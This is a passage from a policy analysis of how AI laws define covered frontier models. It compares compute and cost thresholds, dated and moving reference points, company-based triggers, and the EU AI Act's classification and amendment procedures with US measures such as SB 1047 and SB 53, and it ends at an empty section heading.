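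The May version would have covered a later model that matches the 2024 standard after training with only 3 × 10^25 operations, as well as one trained with 2 × 10^26 operations for $80 million. The final version would have covered neither. The May version guarded against efficiency gains that let capable models stay below the compute threshold, while the final version addressed the risk that cheap computing would bring more and more ordinary models above it.

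The cost condition changed nothing at first, because 10^26 operations cost more than $100 million in 2024. It would have started to matter as prices fell. If p is the price of one operation, the final version's real threshold was

threshold = the larger of 10^26 and ($100 million / p)

Suppose that 10^26 operations cost $200 million when the law takes effect and the price halves every two years. The threshold stays at 10^26 for the first two years, then reaches 2 × 10^26 after four years and 4 × 10^26 after six. The definition therefore adjusts itself by about 1.4x a year once the cost condition applies. The largest training runs have grown about 5x a year, so the number of covered models would still have risen, but more slowly than under a fixed threshold. Changing the $100 million figure would have required a new law, as the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee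 stressed when it defended the bill.

Joining the conditions with "and" also makes a definition easier to evade, because a developer can escape it by failing only the condition that is easiest to game. Joining them with "or" means the developer has to stay below every threshold, but the definition then covers every model that any one condition wrongly includes, so a single badly outdated number can bring in hundreds of harmless models.

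### Dated and moving reference points

A definition can also adjust itself by comparing each model with other models, either those that existed at a fixed date in the past or the best current ones.

The May version of SB 1047 fixed the level of performance at that of a 2024 model trained with more than 10^26 operations, so the clause would have kept covering equally capable models however little compute they needed. But Maldonado writes that the first model to pass 10^26 operations was xAI's Grok 3, in February 2025. Developers would therefore have had no publicly known 2024 model to compare with, and would have had to estimate how well one would have performed.

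Article 3(64) of the EU AI Act defines "high-impact capabilities" by comparison with the most advanced general-purpose models, so the standard rises whenever somebody releases a more advanced one.

An invented example shows the difference. Suppose that a regulator gives every model a capability score, and that a 2024 model trained with 10^26 operations would score 100. The dated definition covers any model that scores at least 100. The moving definition covers any model within 30 points of the best one on the market, and the regulator compares them again each year. (The AI Act itself gives no such margin.)

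| Model | Released | Score | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Year 1 | 110 | Both | Both | Dated only |
| B | Year 1 | 95 | Moving only | Neither | Neither |
| C | Year 2 | 135 | – | Both | Both |
| D | Year 2 | 115 | – | Both | Dated only |
| E | Year 3 | 160 | – | – | Both |

The dated definition covers one model in the first year, three in the second and four in the third, and that number will keep growing as long as developers release models. The moving definition covers two, three and two models in the same years, which is much easier for a regulator with a small staff to oversee.

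But the moving definition stops covering A and D in year 3 only because E scores so much higher. Suppose any model that scores at least 105 can guide a beginner through making a dangerous pathogen. A and D can still do this in year 3, and their risk may even have grown, because people have had time to find ways around their safeguards. The moving definition also covers B in year 1, although B never reaches 105. The definition therefore suits a law aimed at the newest models, but not one aimed at a fixed level of danger.

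A regulator could stop models from dropping out by settling each model's status once, when it is released. All five would then still be covered in year 3. But a new model released that year with a score of 115 would not be covered, while D, with the same score, still would be.

*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) describes a version of this for compute, called a "frontier-connected" threshold. For example, the regulator looks up the largest training run so far at the start of each quarter. Any model trained in the next three months with at least a tenth of that compute has to meet the extra requirements. A developer therefore knows the threshold before it starts training, which removes much of the uncertainty of a moving reference.

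In Kumar and Manning's median forecast, the number of models above the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP rises from 23 at the end of 2024 to 165 at the end of 2028. The forecast implies about 22 new models in 2025 and 48 in 2028. They forecast that a threshold set at a tenth of the compute used in the largest training run would cover only 14 to 16 new models in each of those years, with a 90% range of 6 to 35.

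That forecast is steady partly because Kumar and Manning assume that the largest run's share of all training compute varies within the same range every year, and that developers divide compute between larger and smaller models much as they did before. The actual number of models near the top was less even: 7 in 2020, 19 in 2021, 16 in 2022 and 11 in 2023. It still varied far less than the number above any fixed threshold, which started near zero and kept rising.

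US statutes can also refer to an outside standard that changes. *Defining "Frontier AI"* (Van Arsdale and Frazier, 2023) gives the example of federal drug law, which defines "drug" partly by reference to the United States Pharmacopoeia, including future editions. But federal regulations must name a particular version. Congress could therefore tie a definition of frontier models to a standard that experts regularly revise, though this would hand much of the decision to whoever writes the standard.

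### The export rule of January 2025

The United States briefly had a moving threshold for AI models. In January 2025, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security placed export controls on the weights of certain advanced closed models, whose developers keep the weights private (*Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*). Weights are the trained parameters, and anyone who obtains them can run the model. The rule, which AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* now lists as defunct, started with a threshold of 10^26 operations.

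The rule then exempted any model trained with fewer operations than the most advanced model whose weights anyone could download. The law firm ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow* describes this as letting the scale "float upwards" as developers publish larger open models. If somebody published a model trained with 3 × 10^26 operations, for example, closed models trained with fewer would no longer need a licence. For models built by training an open model further, the threshold applied to the additional training and was 2.5 × 10^25 operations or 25% of the compute used to train the most advanced open model, whichever was higher.

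This reference point suits export controls better than a simple comparison with the best model does. Controls on a model are meant to keep it from foreign users, and they achieve little if those users can download an equally good one for free. In the five-model example, A would lose its coverage when a comparable model became freely available, not just because a competitor released E.

The rule still measured the availability of open models by the number of operations used in training. A very efficient open model could equal the best closed models and hardly move the threshold, leaving American companies under controls that no longer protected anything. A wasteful open model could raise the threshold above the training compute of much more capable closed models. Companies also had to classify their own models by comparing them with a competitor's training run. They could rely on the bureau's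 guidance or on technical opinions from the US AI Safety Institute and the Department of Energy, but ArentFox Schiff expected its clients to find the task difficult.

### Covering what is unfamiliar

If lawmakers worry that nobody knows what a new model can do, they can try to write a definition that measures this directly. Bullock and colleagues find a precedent in the Toxic Substances Control Act, the main US law on industrial chemicals. The Environmental Protection Agency keeps an inventory of chemicals that companies make or have made in the country. Any chemical not on the list counts as new, and a manufacturer needs the agency's permission before producing it. Absence from the list is enough to trigger review, so lawmakers don't have to predict which new chemicals will be dangerous.

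An AI regulator could keep a similar inventory of models that it understands. New models would start outside the inventory, subject to full duties, and would move onto it as testing and experience made their risks clear. This definition would adjust as fast as regulators learn, whereas a moving reference adjusts as fast as companies release better models. Model A would still be under the law in year 3 if nobody had yet worked out what it could do.

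Chemicals, however, are easier to list than models, because a compound has the same structure whoever makes it, whereas a developer can change a model slightly every week and users can give it new tools. The regulator would have to decide how different a model must be to count as new. Van Arsdale and Frazier suggest a parallel in generic medicines, whose makers get a lighter review by showing that their product is similar enough to an approved drug. A developer would have a strong incentive to make the same argument for a new model. Bullock and colleagues accept that the idea is hard to put into practice, and think it would probably need either a proxy for unknown abilities or a regulator with the power to classify models.

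Once the regulator knows that a model can help people make weapons, the model is no longer an unknown, but it should still be regulated. The inventory would therefore work as one part of a definition, alongside a rule for dangers that regulators have already confirmed.

### Regulating companies instead of models

Ball and Ramakrishnan would avoid most of these problems by applying the law to large AI developers. Their sample wording defines a "covered frontier developer" as a person or company that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to do so in the current one. They offer the figure only as an illustration. A legislature could instead count spending on computing alone, or combine the two measures.

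Ball and Ramakrishnan expect a test based on the company to go out of date more slowly, because the leading companies change less often than their models. In September 2024, shortly before the veto of SB 1047, OpenAI released its reasoning model o1 and o1-mini, a much smaller version that beat many leading models at mathematics and coding. Ball and Ramakrishnan think o1-mini would almost certainly have fallen outside SB 1047. A law that covered OpenAI as a company would have applied to its work on both o1 and o1-mini.

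Some risks also don't come from any single model. A company may fail to protect a valuable training method from foreign spies, or hire somebody who sabotages its safety systems. It may run hundreds of small models together on one task. Ball and Ramakrishnan imagine a developer with a powerful agent that lacks knowledge of how to make biological threats and a weaker model that has it. The two could be dangerous together even if each is fairly safe alone.

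They compare AI developers to banks. Regulators can approve a drug as a product because it stays much the same after it leaves the factory, but they supervise the bank itself because its products can become risky overnight if it is badly run. Under a similar law, an AI developer could report regularly on any dangerous abilities it had found, and again before a decision likely to bring a large gain in capability. This would avoid having to decide whether an updated model counts as a new one.

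Companies might try to divide their spending among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that banking and labour law already have tests for companies under common control, and that leading AI developers are so few that such a trick would be obvious. The wording of the trigger may cause more trouble, because their sample definition of covered research refers to reasoning "comparable to or surpassing that of typical human cognition", which brings back some of the vagueness they want to avoid.

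*The California Report* gives other reasons for caution about general company measures. Small firms can build influential models, as the Chinese company DeepSeek showed, and a test of overall size could cover a huge company from another industry that is only experimenting with AI. Counting only AI spending addresses the second problem but not the first.

### Compute first, then capability tests

Arnold and Bernardo prefer to keep the model as the starting point, and for now they consider compute thresholds better than thresholds based on the developer. Like Heim and Koessler, they would use compute as a first filter, then test the capabilities of the models above the threshold to decide whether the full duties apply.

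Compute and testing partly make up for each other's faults. Compute gives early warning and spares most developers the cost of testing. The tests then remove large but harmless models. This makes a low compute threshold more tolerable, because the developers it catches unnecessarily only have to go through a round of tests instead of years of regulation.

Arnold and Bernardo also defend training compute against the argument that inference has made it irrelevant. Using more compute at inference improves a model's answers, but when inference compute is equal, a model with more training compute still tends to do better. They accept that distilled models are a serious gap. If a rule only requires paperwork, they would let a developer file once for a group of similar models. If it is meant to prevent a particular danger, they think it may have to cover the distilled versions too.

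They would then narrow the law with other tools. The law could exempt some groups, such as small businesses, or give them lighter duties. It could also release individual models later, for instance if a model had been in use for months without adding to the risk in question. This resembles the chemical inventory, except that the developer might have to produce the evidence.

### A small developer with a dangerous model

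Suppose a company with 40 employees and a yearly budget of $30 million trains a model with 3 × 10^24 operations. The model turns out to be very good at helping beginners make a dangerous pathogen, and the company plans to publish the weights.

Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample law would not apply, because the company spends about 3% of the required amount. Lowering the trigger to $25 million would cover it, but also many start-ups they want to spare. They write that they have no "very good answer" if dangerous abilities spread to companies far behind the leaders. A separate law for smaller firms might work while there were only a few of them. For a larger number, they mention heavy investment in defences and strict limits on who may possess powerful models, which would threaten personal liberty.

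A compute filter followed by capability tests would also miss the model if the filter were set at the EU's 10^25, because nobody would have to run the tests that could reveal the danger. A filter at 10^24 would bring the model in for testing, but more models would need testing. Kumar and Manning's data contain 19 notable models above 10^24 by the end of 2023, compared with 4 above 10^25, and the true difference is larger because the data leave out many smaller models. The regulator would also have to keep lowering the filter as compute requirements fell. If the law exempted small businesses, as Arnold and Bernardo suggest it sometimes should, the company would be exempt even with the lower filter.

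The compute filter still works better here because a regulator can lower its threshold without imposing full duties on every company it covers. A spending trigger could also have lighter tiers, but it would be less useful for identifying which of a company's models needed testing.

SB 1047's May version might not have covered the model either, because its capability clause referred to benchmarks of general performance, and a model can be average in general and excellent at one dangerous task. In the findings of California's current law, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces, the legislature accepts that models from smaller companies may come to pose catastrophic risks and that it may then need to pass another law to address them.

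A capability clause joined by "or" could cover the company directly. Ball and Ramakrishnan cautiously allow for one in a note, under which the law could cover a developer of any size whose system clearly shows certain highly dangerous abilities. But somebody has to discover the ability first. A company of 40 people may not have the expertise to test for it, and the clause gives the company a reason not to try. The regulator would need its own testers, or reports from outside researchers and from the sites that host open models. It would need them before the company published the weights, because nobody can recall downloaded copies.

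## The European Union: amending the threshold and designating single models

The EU's AI Act combines a compute threshold, a capability test and a power to designate single models. In principle, a small company's dangerous model could come under the Act's strictest rules without crossing any numerical threshold, as long as the model is general-purpose and the European Commission learns of the danger. Articles 51 and 52 set out how general-purpose models are classified as posing "systemic risk", and Article 97 governs how the Commission can change the criteria.

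### Two ways to meet the definition

According to the European Commission's *Article 51* page, a general-purpose model counts as posing systemic risk under the Act if it has "high impact capabilities", judged with suitable technical tools such as benchmarks. It also counts if the Commission decides that it has equivalent capabilities or an equivalent impact.

In a separate paragraph, the Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 operations. Crossing the threshold is therefore evidence that the model meets the capability condition, not a third condition. A model that performs as well as the most advanced ones meets the capability condition even if its training took only 5 × 10^24 operations, and its provider has the same duty to notify the Commission.

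But the capability condition is hard to apply without the presumption. Article 51 names no benchmark or score, and a small developer may never compare its model with the leading ones. Counting training operations is much easier. *Recital 111*, one of the explanatory paragraphs that precede the Act's articles, describes compute as one relevant approximation of capability at the time the Act took effect. It says the initial threshold should be adjusted as technology and industry change.

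The Commission can also designate a model based on its impact. The recital mentions models that significantly affect the EU's internal market because of their reach, so the Commission could designate a model that thousands of businesses rely on, even if it is much less capable than the leading models.

### Notification and rebuttal

Suppose a developer plans a training run of 6 × 10^25 operations, six times the EU's threshold. Under the procedure on the European Commission's *Article 52* page, the developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model meeting the capability condition, or of learning that it will. Developers can estimate compute from their plans, so the two weeks will often start before training does. The notification must include information showing why the model meets the condition.

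When the developer notifies the Commission, it can argue that the model "exceptionally" poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. If the Commission finds the arguments too weak, it rejects them and the model keeps its classification. The burden of proof is on the developer, and Article 52 sets no deadline for the Commission's answer.

This rebuttal suits an unusual model better than an ordinary one that has fallen behind. Suppose that by the time the developer releases its model, competitors have trained theirs with ten times as much compute and get much better results. The model then no longer has high-impact capabilities as the Act defines them, because it doesn't match the most advanced models. But the test in Article 52 is whether the model poses systemic risk, and exceptions are meant to be rare. If dozens of ordinary models cross 10^25 every year, dozens of developers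 can make the same argument, and the Commission has to answer each of them separately, whereas changing the threshold would deal with all of them at once.

If a developer stays silent, the Commission can designate the model itself once it learns of the risks.

### Designating a single model

The Commission can begin a designation on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from the Act's scientific panel. According to the European Commission, the panel has 60 independent experts who advise the AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees general-purpose models. The panel can issue an alert if it suspects that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or meets the conditions of Article 51, according to the European Commission's *Article 90* page. The alert must describe the facts, give reasons and name a contact at the provider.

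An alert needs the support of at least a simple majority of the panel's members, according to SpringLex's *Article 18 Procedure to issue qualified alerts* (2025), an unofficial copy of the panel's rules. With all 60 seats filled, that means 31 votes. The Commission doesn't have to act on the alert, but it can investigate the model after informing the AI Board, on which the member states sit.

The drafting is slightly inconsistent. Article 52 mentions only alerts about a concrete risk as a basis for designation, not alerts that a model meets the conditions of Article 51. This probably makes little difference, because the Commission can use what the panel has told it to designate a model on its own initiative.

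Annex XIII lists the criteria that the Commission has to consider:

- the number of parameters
- the quality or size of the training data, for example in tokens
- the training compute, or related figures such as the cost, duration or energy use of training
- the kinds of input and output that the model handles, including special types such as biological sequences
- benchmarks and evaluations of its capabilities, including how many tasks it can do without further training, how well it learns new ones, its autonomy and scalability, and its tools
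- its reach in the internal market, which the annex presumes to be high at 10,000 registered business users in the EU
- the number of registered end users

Recital 111 refers to a model's "level of autonomy and scalability, or the tools it has access to", which is nearly the same wording as the annex. The European Commission goes further in its guidance on AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with limited supervision), saying that autonomy or tool use "can be decisive" in a designation. This makes Annex XIII much broader than the compute threshold. Two models with the same training compute can differ greatly in risk if one only answers questions and the other can run programs and place orders.

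The wording doesn't specify whose tools count. A developer may release a model without any tools, and a customer may later connect it to a company's payment system. If the Commission counts tools that customers add, a model's status could depend on choices its developer doesn't control, but counting only the developer's tools could miss the most dangerous uses. The recital somewhat supports counting customers' tools, since it notes that people may understand a model's full capabilities better after its release, or when businesses start to work with it.

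The annex assigns no weights to its criteria and, apart from the figure for business users, sets no minimum values. The recital calls for an overall assessment. This lets the Commission deal with models the Act's drafters didn't foresee, but a developer can't work out in advance whether the Commission will designate its model.

A provider can ask the Commission to reconsider a designation once at least six months have passed, and must give objective, detailed reasons that have arisen since the designation. If the Commission keeps the designation, the provider must wait at least another six months before asking again. Article 52 does not give this right to a provider whose model crossed the compute threshold and whose rebuttal failed.

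There is no public sign that the Commission had designated any model by late November 2026. Reuters' *AI models with systemic risks given pointers on how to comply* (2025) refers to models that the Commission "has determined have systemic risks", which could suggest otherwise, but it was published in July 2025, before these rules applied, and models above the threshold are covered without a decision. Article 52 also requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it current, but sets no date for the first edition.

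### How a delegated act changes the threshold

Under Article 51(3), the Commission "shall" adopt delegated acts to amend the threshold when this is necessary to keep up with the state of the art. The Commission therefore has a duty as well as a power to amend it, though it also judges when a change is necessary. Article 97 sets out the procedure. It is reproduced in *Chapter XI* of the online edition of the Act published by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from advanced AI.

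1. The Commission drafts the act. The recital asks the AI Office to consult scientists, industry, civil society and other experts on the threshold.
2. Before adopting the act, the Commission consults experts whom each member state has chosen. They give advice but have no veto.
3. The Commission adopts the act and notifies the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, at the same time.
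4. Parliament and the Council have three months to object, and either can extend this by another three. An objection from one of them is enough to stop the act, but neither can rewrite it.
5. If neither objects, the act enters into force. This can happen earlier if both tell the Commission that they won't object.

An act that the Commission adopted and notified in mid-January 2027 would normally take effect in mid-April, or in mid-July with the extension. Drafting and consultation take additional time, which Article 97 doesn't limit.

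A threshold that was right when the Commission adopted it would still be roughly right when it took effect six months later. If the compute needed for a capability falls threefold each year, it falls by a factor of about 1.7 in six months. The largest training runs, which grow fivefold a year, would grow by a factor of about 2.2. The longer delay comes before adoption, while the Commission decides whether to act.

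The legislature keeps some control over the power itself. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a copy of the regulation that amended the Act in July 2026, the Commission has this power for five years from 1 August 2024. It must report on its use of the power at least nine months before the period ends, by about the start of November 2028. The power then renews for another five years unless Parliament or the Council opposes this at least three months before the period ends.

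Parliament or the Council can also revoke the power at any time. Acts already in force would remain valid, so a revised threshold would stay in place, and only new legislation could change it.

### What needs new legislation

The Commission's powers cover some parts of the definition and not others.

| Part of the definition | Where it is | How it can change |
|---|---|---|
| Presumption above 10^25 operations | Article 51(2) | Delegated act |
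| Benchmarks and indicators of high-impact capabilities | To be added under Article 51(3) | Delegated act |
| Criteria for designating a model | Annex XIII | Delegated act |
| Meaning of "general-purpose AI model", "high-impact capabilities" and "systemic risk" | Article 3 | New legislation |
| Usual mark of 10^23 operations for a general-purpose model | Commission guidelines | New guidelines |
| Status of one model below the threshold | Commission decision | Designation or reassessment |

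Article 97 lists every provision that lets the Commission adopt delegated acts, and Article 3 is not among them. The Article 3 definition of a general-purpose model, which the Future of Life Institute's *Article 51* quotes, requires a model to have "significant generality", to be able to perform a wide range of distinct tasks competently, and to be suitable for integration into a variety of other systems or applications. The definition excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they are placed on the market.

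Parliament and the Council would have to pass an amending regulation to change that text. They passed one, the 2026 Omnibus, that redefined "safety component", a term from the Act's rules on high-risk systems.

The definition also limits designation, because the Commission can designate only general-purpose models. Even if it added criteria on dangerous abilities to Annex XIII, it could not designate a model that does one dangerous thing very well and little else. This leaves many specialised biological models outside the rules.

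It is less clear whether a delegated act could abolish the compute test. Article 51(3) allows the Commission to amend thresholds and to "supplement" benchmarks and indicators. Adding a benchmark score alongside the compute threshold easily fits that wording. Deleting the threshold and relying on benchmarks alone would go further than amending a number, and a company harmed by this could argue that such a change requires legislation. The article also refers to thresholds in its first paragraph, but that paragraph contains no number, so the reference doesn't settle the question.

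The power over Annex XIII has a similar limit. The Commission can amend the annex by "specifying and updating" the criteria. Raising the figure of 10,000 business users would be an update, but it is debatable whether adding a new criterion would be.

### What guidelines can do

The Commission can also explain how it interprets the Act. Its July 2025 guidelines, C(2025) 5045, help companies work out whether a model is general-purpose and whether they are its provider, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission adopted guidelines on scope of obligations for general-purpose AI models*. *EU AI Act unpacked #27*, a note by the law firm Freshfields, points out that the guidelines are not binding but that the Commission will base its enforcement on them. A company that ignores them therefore takes a risk, even though a court could interpret the Act differently.

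Guidelines are the quickest of these instruments to change, because there is no period for Parliament or the Council to object. The Commission published a draft for consultation in April 2025 and the final text in July. Orrick, another law firm, compares the two in *EU Commission* (2025) and finds that the Commission changed its position on several points. The firm expects the guidelines to change further as the technology does.

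The Commission's guidelines can affect which models cross the 10^25 threshold without changing the threshold itself, because they explain what to count. Suppose a model's total is 1.1 × 10^25 operations, of which 2 × 10^24 were used to generate synthetic training examples that the developer then discarded. If new guidelines left out discarded examples, the total would fall to 9 × 10^24 and the presumption would no longer apply. But the Commission has limited room for such changes. Under Recital 111, the total includes pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning that is meant to improve a model before deployment. Guidelines that left out any of these altogether would contradict the recital.

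The European Commission dates its guidelines on the scope of the rules for general-purpose AI to 18 July 2025, and Reuters reported their release that Friday. A note by the law firm Mayer Brown (2026) gives the publication date as 18 July 2026, which could mean that the Commission has issued a second version. The year is probably a mistake, since that date fell on a Saturday and there is no other sign of a revision.

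### Where the threshold stands

The threshold was still 10^25 at the start of December 2026. The European Commission's online text of Article 51, which includes amendments up to 27 July 2026, showed that number in late November. Even if the Commission had adopted a delegated act in November, the three-month objection period would normally have delayed it until at least February 2027.

The Commission had been considering a change for well over a year. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold*, for the regulatory news service MLex, that the Commission would brief member states on its plans in September 2025. France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to reduce the burden on their own companies. The Commission preferred to change the threshold by delegated act rather than as part of its wider simplification of EU digital rules.

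LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) summarises an internal Commission note on the year's priorities that MLex saw in February 2026. Procedural rules for enforcing the Act against providers of general-purpose models were first on the list, which also included a review of the compute threshold. The Commission had moved down other items, including work on "systemic-risk criteria", and it was unclear whether these would have to wait until 2027.

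Two months later, Bertuzzi (2026) wrote in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that the Commission still had not committed to an update, although experts and EU governments had urged one. The two reports are consistent, because a review can end without a change.

The Omnibus, which entered into force on 27 July 2026, left Articles 51 and 52 and Annex XIII unchanged. The Future of Life Institute's copy shows no amendments between Article 50 and Article 56. The Omnibus reworded Article 97 only to add two unrelated powers, so the Commission keeps its powers over the threshold and Annex XIII on the same terms.

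Enforcement started a week later, on 2 August, when the Commission gained the power to investigate providers of general-purpose models and fine them. According to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic in the autumn how many safety incidents had happened, how they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed in response. His account of the AI Board's meeting on 18 November covers company support, testing and the member states' experience with the Act, but mentions no proposal on the threshold.

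### Raising the threshold

The practical argument for raising the threshold is that too many models now cross it. The current number is based on the technology of late 2023, and in April 2026 Bertuzzi expected tens of models to exceed it within months. One model above the threshold is Meta's Llama 3 405B, an open model from 2024. Its training took about 3.8 × 10^25 operations, according to an estimate by the Austrian regulator RTR cited in Digital Magazin's *GPAI Sicherheitsstandards*, a German trade press article. The Act still presumes that a model of this size has high-impact capabilities, although the leading developers have since advanced well beyond it.

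The Act's wording also gives this side some support. It provides for a threshold that reflects the state of the art, and it defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models. As those models improve, a fixed threshold covers more and more models that don't meet that definition.

Raising the threshold to 10^26 operations would match California and New York. But by Epoch AI's estimates, only two models had crossed that level by mid-2025, and one of them was doubtful, so a threshold of 10^26 would then have removed the presumption from most of the leading models. Kumar and Manning describe a method that gives a smaller increase, which sets the threshold at a tenth of the largest training run. If the largest known run is about 5 × 10^26 operations, the threshold would be 5 × 10^25. Llama 3 405B would lose the presumption, but a model trained with 6 × 10^25 operations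 would keep it.

A higher threshold would give European companies only limited relief, because it would remove only the presumption. A provider whose model matched the most advanced ones would still have to notify the Commission and meet the same duties. The main beneficiaries would be companies with large but unremarkable models, which could otherwise avoid those duties only through the rebuttal. Bertuzzi reported in 2025 that Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher, was among the experts who supported both a revised threshold and a rebuttal mechanism. The Act already has a rebuttal mechanism, so they presumably wanted one that is easier to use.

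### Keeping it

Article 51(3) gives algorithmic improvements and more efficient hardware as examples of developments that might call for a new threshold. Better algorithms are a reason to lower the threshold, while better hardware is a reason to raise it. If the law aims at a fixed level of danger, keeping the threshold unchanged is already a compromise between the two.

Keeping the threshold also helps the Commission learn which models exist, because providers have to notify it of models above the threshold. The Commission has to find models below it by other means. It can't designate a model it doesn't know about, and the scientific panel depends on what its members happen to learn. Notification is a much smaller burden on a company than the full set of duties, but under Article 52 a provider that has to notify also takes on those duties unless its rebuttal succeeds. The Commission therefore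 can't require only notification from the providers of mid-sized models.

The Commission can reduce the burden of a low threshold by choosing which companies to investigate. In *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026), Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a nonprofit that assesses AI companies' risk management, says that regulators should concentrate on the few providers with the most capable models. The Commission could do that whether the threshold is 10^25 or 10^26. But the law still applies to the other companies above the threshold, and a cautious one will pay for evaluations and security even if it doesn't expect an investigation.

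The safety incidents of 2026 have strengthened calls for strict enforcement. Uuk describes an open letter in which several organisations and researchers asked EU leaders to fully enforce the existing rules, arguing that the newest models had acquired dangerous abilities to carry out cyberattacks. The letter is only a weak argument for keeping the threshold at 10^25, since it is about the most capable models, which a moderately higher threshold would probably still cover.

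The same letter calls for the EU to build the capacity to check claims about compute use, because the strictest duties depend on what providers declare about themselves. Without such checks, a developer just above the threshold could report a total just below it, wherever the Commission sets it.

### Replacing it

Critics of compute as a criterion want a different measure. Digital Magazin calls it a structural weakness that an efficient model below the threshold can be more dangerous than an inefficient one just above it. Changing the threshold would not fix this.

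The Act already allows for a partial replacement. Recital 111 says that thresholds and benchmarks should be strong predictors of a model's generality, capabilities and systemic risk, and could also take account of how many people the model may affect. The Commission could, for example, adopt a delegated act that names a set of tests and a score that indicates high-impact capabilities. A provider with a capable model trained with 5 × 10^24 operations could then compare it with a clear standard.

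Such a list would need regular updates as models outgrew the tests. A company that never tested its model could also claim not to know that the model met the standard, unless the Commission tested it. Compute would remain useful for choosing which models to test, much as Heim and Koessler propose.

According to the February note, the Commission prioritised its review of the compute threshold and lowered the priority of its work on systemic-risk criteria. If it raises the threshold before adopting benchmarks, a capable model below the new threshold will be covered only if its provider judges that it matches the most advanced models or the Commission designates it.

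## The United States: agency rules and recommendations to legislatures

No American regulator clearly has the European Commission's power to amend the compute threshold in a law on advanced models. Two arrangements would have given an agency something similar, but President Trump revoked one and Governor Newsom vetoed the other. The laws that California, New York and Illinois have passed since then set the threshold at 10^26 operations in the statute itself, so changing it takes a vote of the legislature. These laws differ in how much they require officials to do between votes.

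### Executive Order 14110

President Biden's order of 30 October 2023 gave the official responsible for updating the definition more freedom than any later American arrangement. It required companies to report to the government on powerful models and large computing clusters. Section 4.2(b) directed the Secretary of Commerce to define the "technical conditions" that determined which models and clusters were covered, in consultation with the Secretaries of State, Defense and Energy and the Director of National Intelligence, and to update them "as needed on a regular basis". The conditions did not have to involve compute. The Secretary could have switched to a score on a hacking test, for example, whereas the European Commission probably could not abandon compute under the EU's AI Act.

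The Secretary could choose conditions only within the order's broad description of a "dual-use foundation model." Such a model had to contain at least tens of billions of parameters and either be good at tasks that seriously threaten security or public health or be easy to modify so that it became good at them. A model with three billion parameters would probably have fallen outside the description, however dangerous it was.

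Until the department acted, an interim threshold of 10^26 operations applied, with a lower one for models trained mainly on biological sequences. Companies therefore had a definition to work with even if the department did nothing. In September 2024 the department proposed a detailed reporting rule that kept 10^26, but it had not finished the rule when President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. The official with the widest power to update the definition never changed the number in the almost 15 months that the order was in force.

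In June 2026, a newer White House order set up a voluntary framework for some developers to share models with the government before release, according to *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026), an analysis by the Future of Privacy Forum, a Washington think tank. A company that disagrees with the choice of models can decline to take part, so the definition matters much less.

### SB 1047: an agency that would have reset the numbers

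The final version of California's SB 1047 contained an updating power, although two papers from the Institute for Law & AI disagree on whether it did. The enrolled text of the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), the version that went to the governor, uses thresholds of 10^26 operations for training and 3 × 10^25 for fine-tuning before 1 January 2027. After that date, it replaces both numbers with thresholds that the state's Government Operations Agency would determine. If the agency missed the deadline, the old numbers would have stayed in force until it adopted new ones.

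The agency had to issue new regulations every year. Its thresholds had to reflect the current technology and science, and to cover models that pose a "significant risk" of critical harm, such as a biological weapon that causes mass casualties. The bill also told the agency what to consider:

- similar thresholds in federal law, guidance or regulations
- comments from academics, companies, open-source developers and government bodies
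- the compute used to train covered models that were reasonably likely to cause or enable critical harm

The last item is oddly narrow. A dangerous model trained below the compute threshold would be the best evidence that the threshold was too high, but it would not be a covered model. The agency could still have learned about such a model from public comments.

The regulations would also have needed the approval of a new Board of Frontier Models. The governor would have appointed five of its nine members, subject to confirmation by the state Senate: one from the AI industry, one from the open-source community, and one expert each in weapons, AI safety and the cybersecurity of infrastructure. Legislative leaders would have appointed the other four. Members could not have a financial interest in a company the board regulated. The legislature would not have voted on the thresholds, but it would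 have had some influence over them through its appointments.

The bill limited the agency's power to lower the threshold by also requiring that a covered model cost more than $100 million to train. The agency could not change that figure, which rose automatically with inflation. Suppose that 10^26 operations cost $200 million. Even if the agency set the compute threshold at 10^25, a model would still need more than 5 × 10^25 operations to cost more than $100 million. If the price of computing then halved, 10^26 operations would cost $100 million, and lowering the compute threshold below 10^26 would not bring in any more models. The agency could have raised the threshold as the number of covered models grew, but it could have done much less about dangerous models that needed ever less compute, although the bill directed it to target risk.

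### What SB 53 counts

California's current law, SB 53, applies to a "foundation model" trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. The total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer. If a company uses 9 × 10^25 operations for pretraining and another 2 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning, the total is 1.1 × 10^26 and the model is covered. An update can therefore bring an existing model under the law, even months after its first release.

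The EU counts the computation that a developer uses to generate synthetic training data, but the text does not mention it. The text says only what the total "shall include", so a court could either count this computation or exclude it. The text also does not mention computation by users after release.

A separate definition, that of "frontier developer", protects companies that modify other people's models, because a frontier developer must itself have used, or intend to use, enough computing power to meet the threshold. A start-up that takes an open model trained with 3 × 10^26 operations and fine-tunes it with 10^23 of its own therefore has no duties under the law. A developer that has started training but not yet reached the threshold is covered if it intends to use enough computing power to reach it.

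### How the Attorney General lost the power to update it

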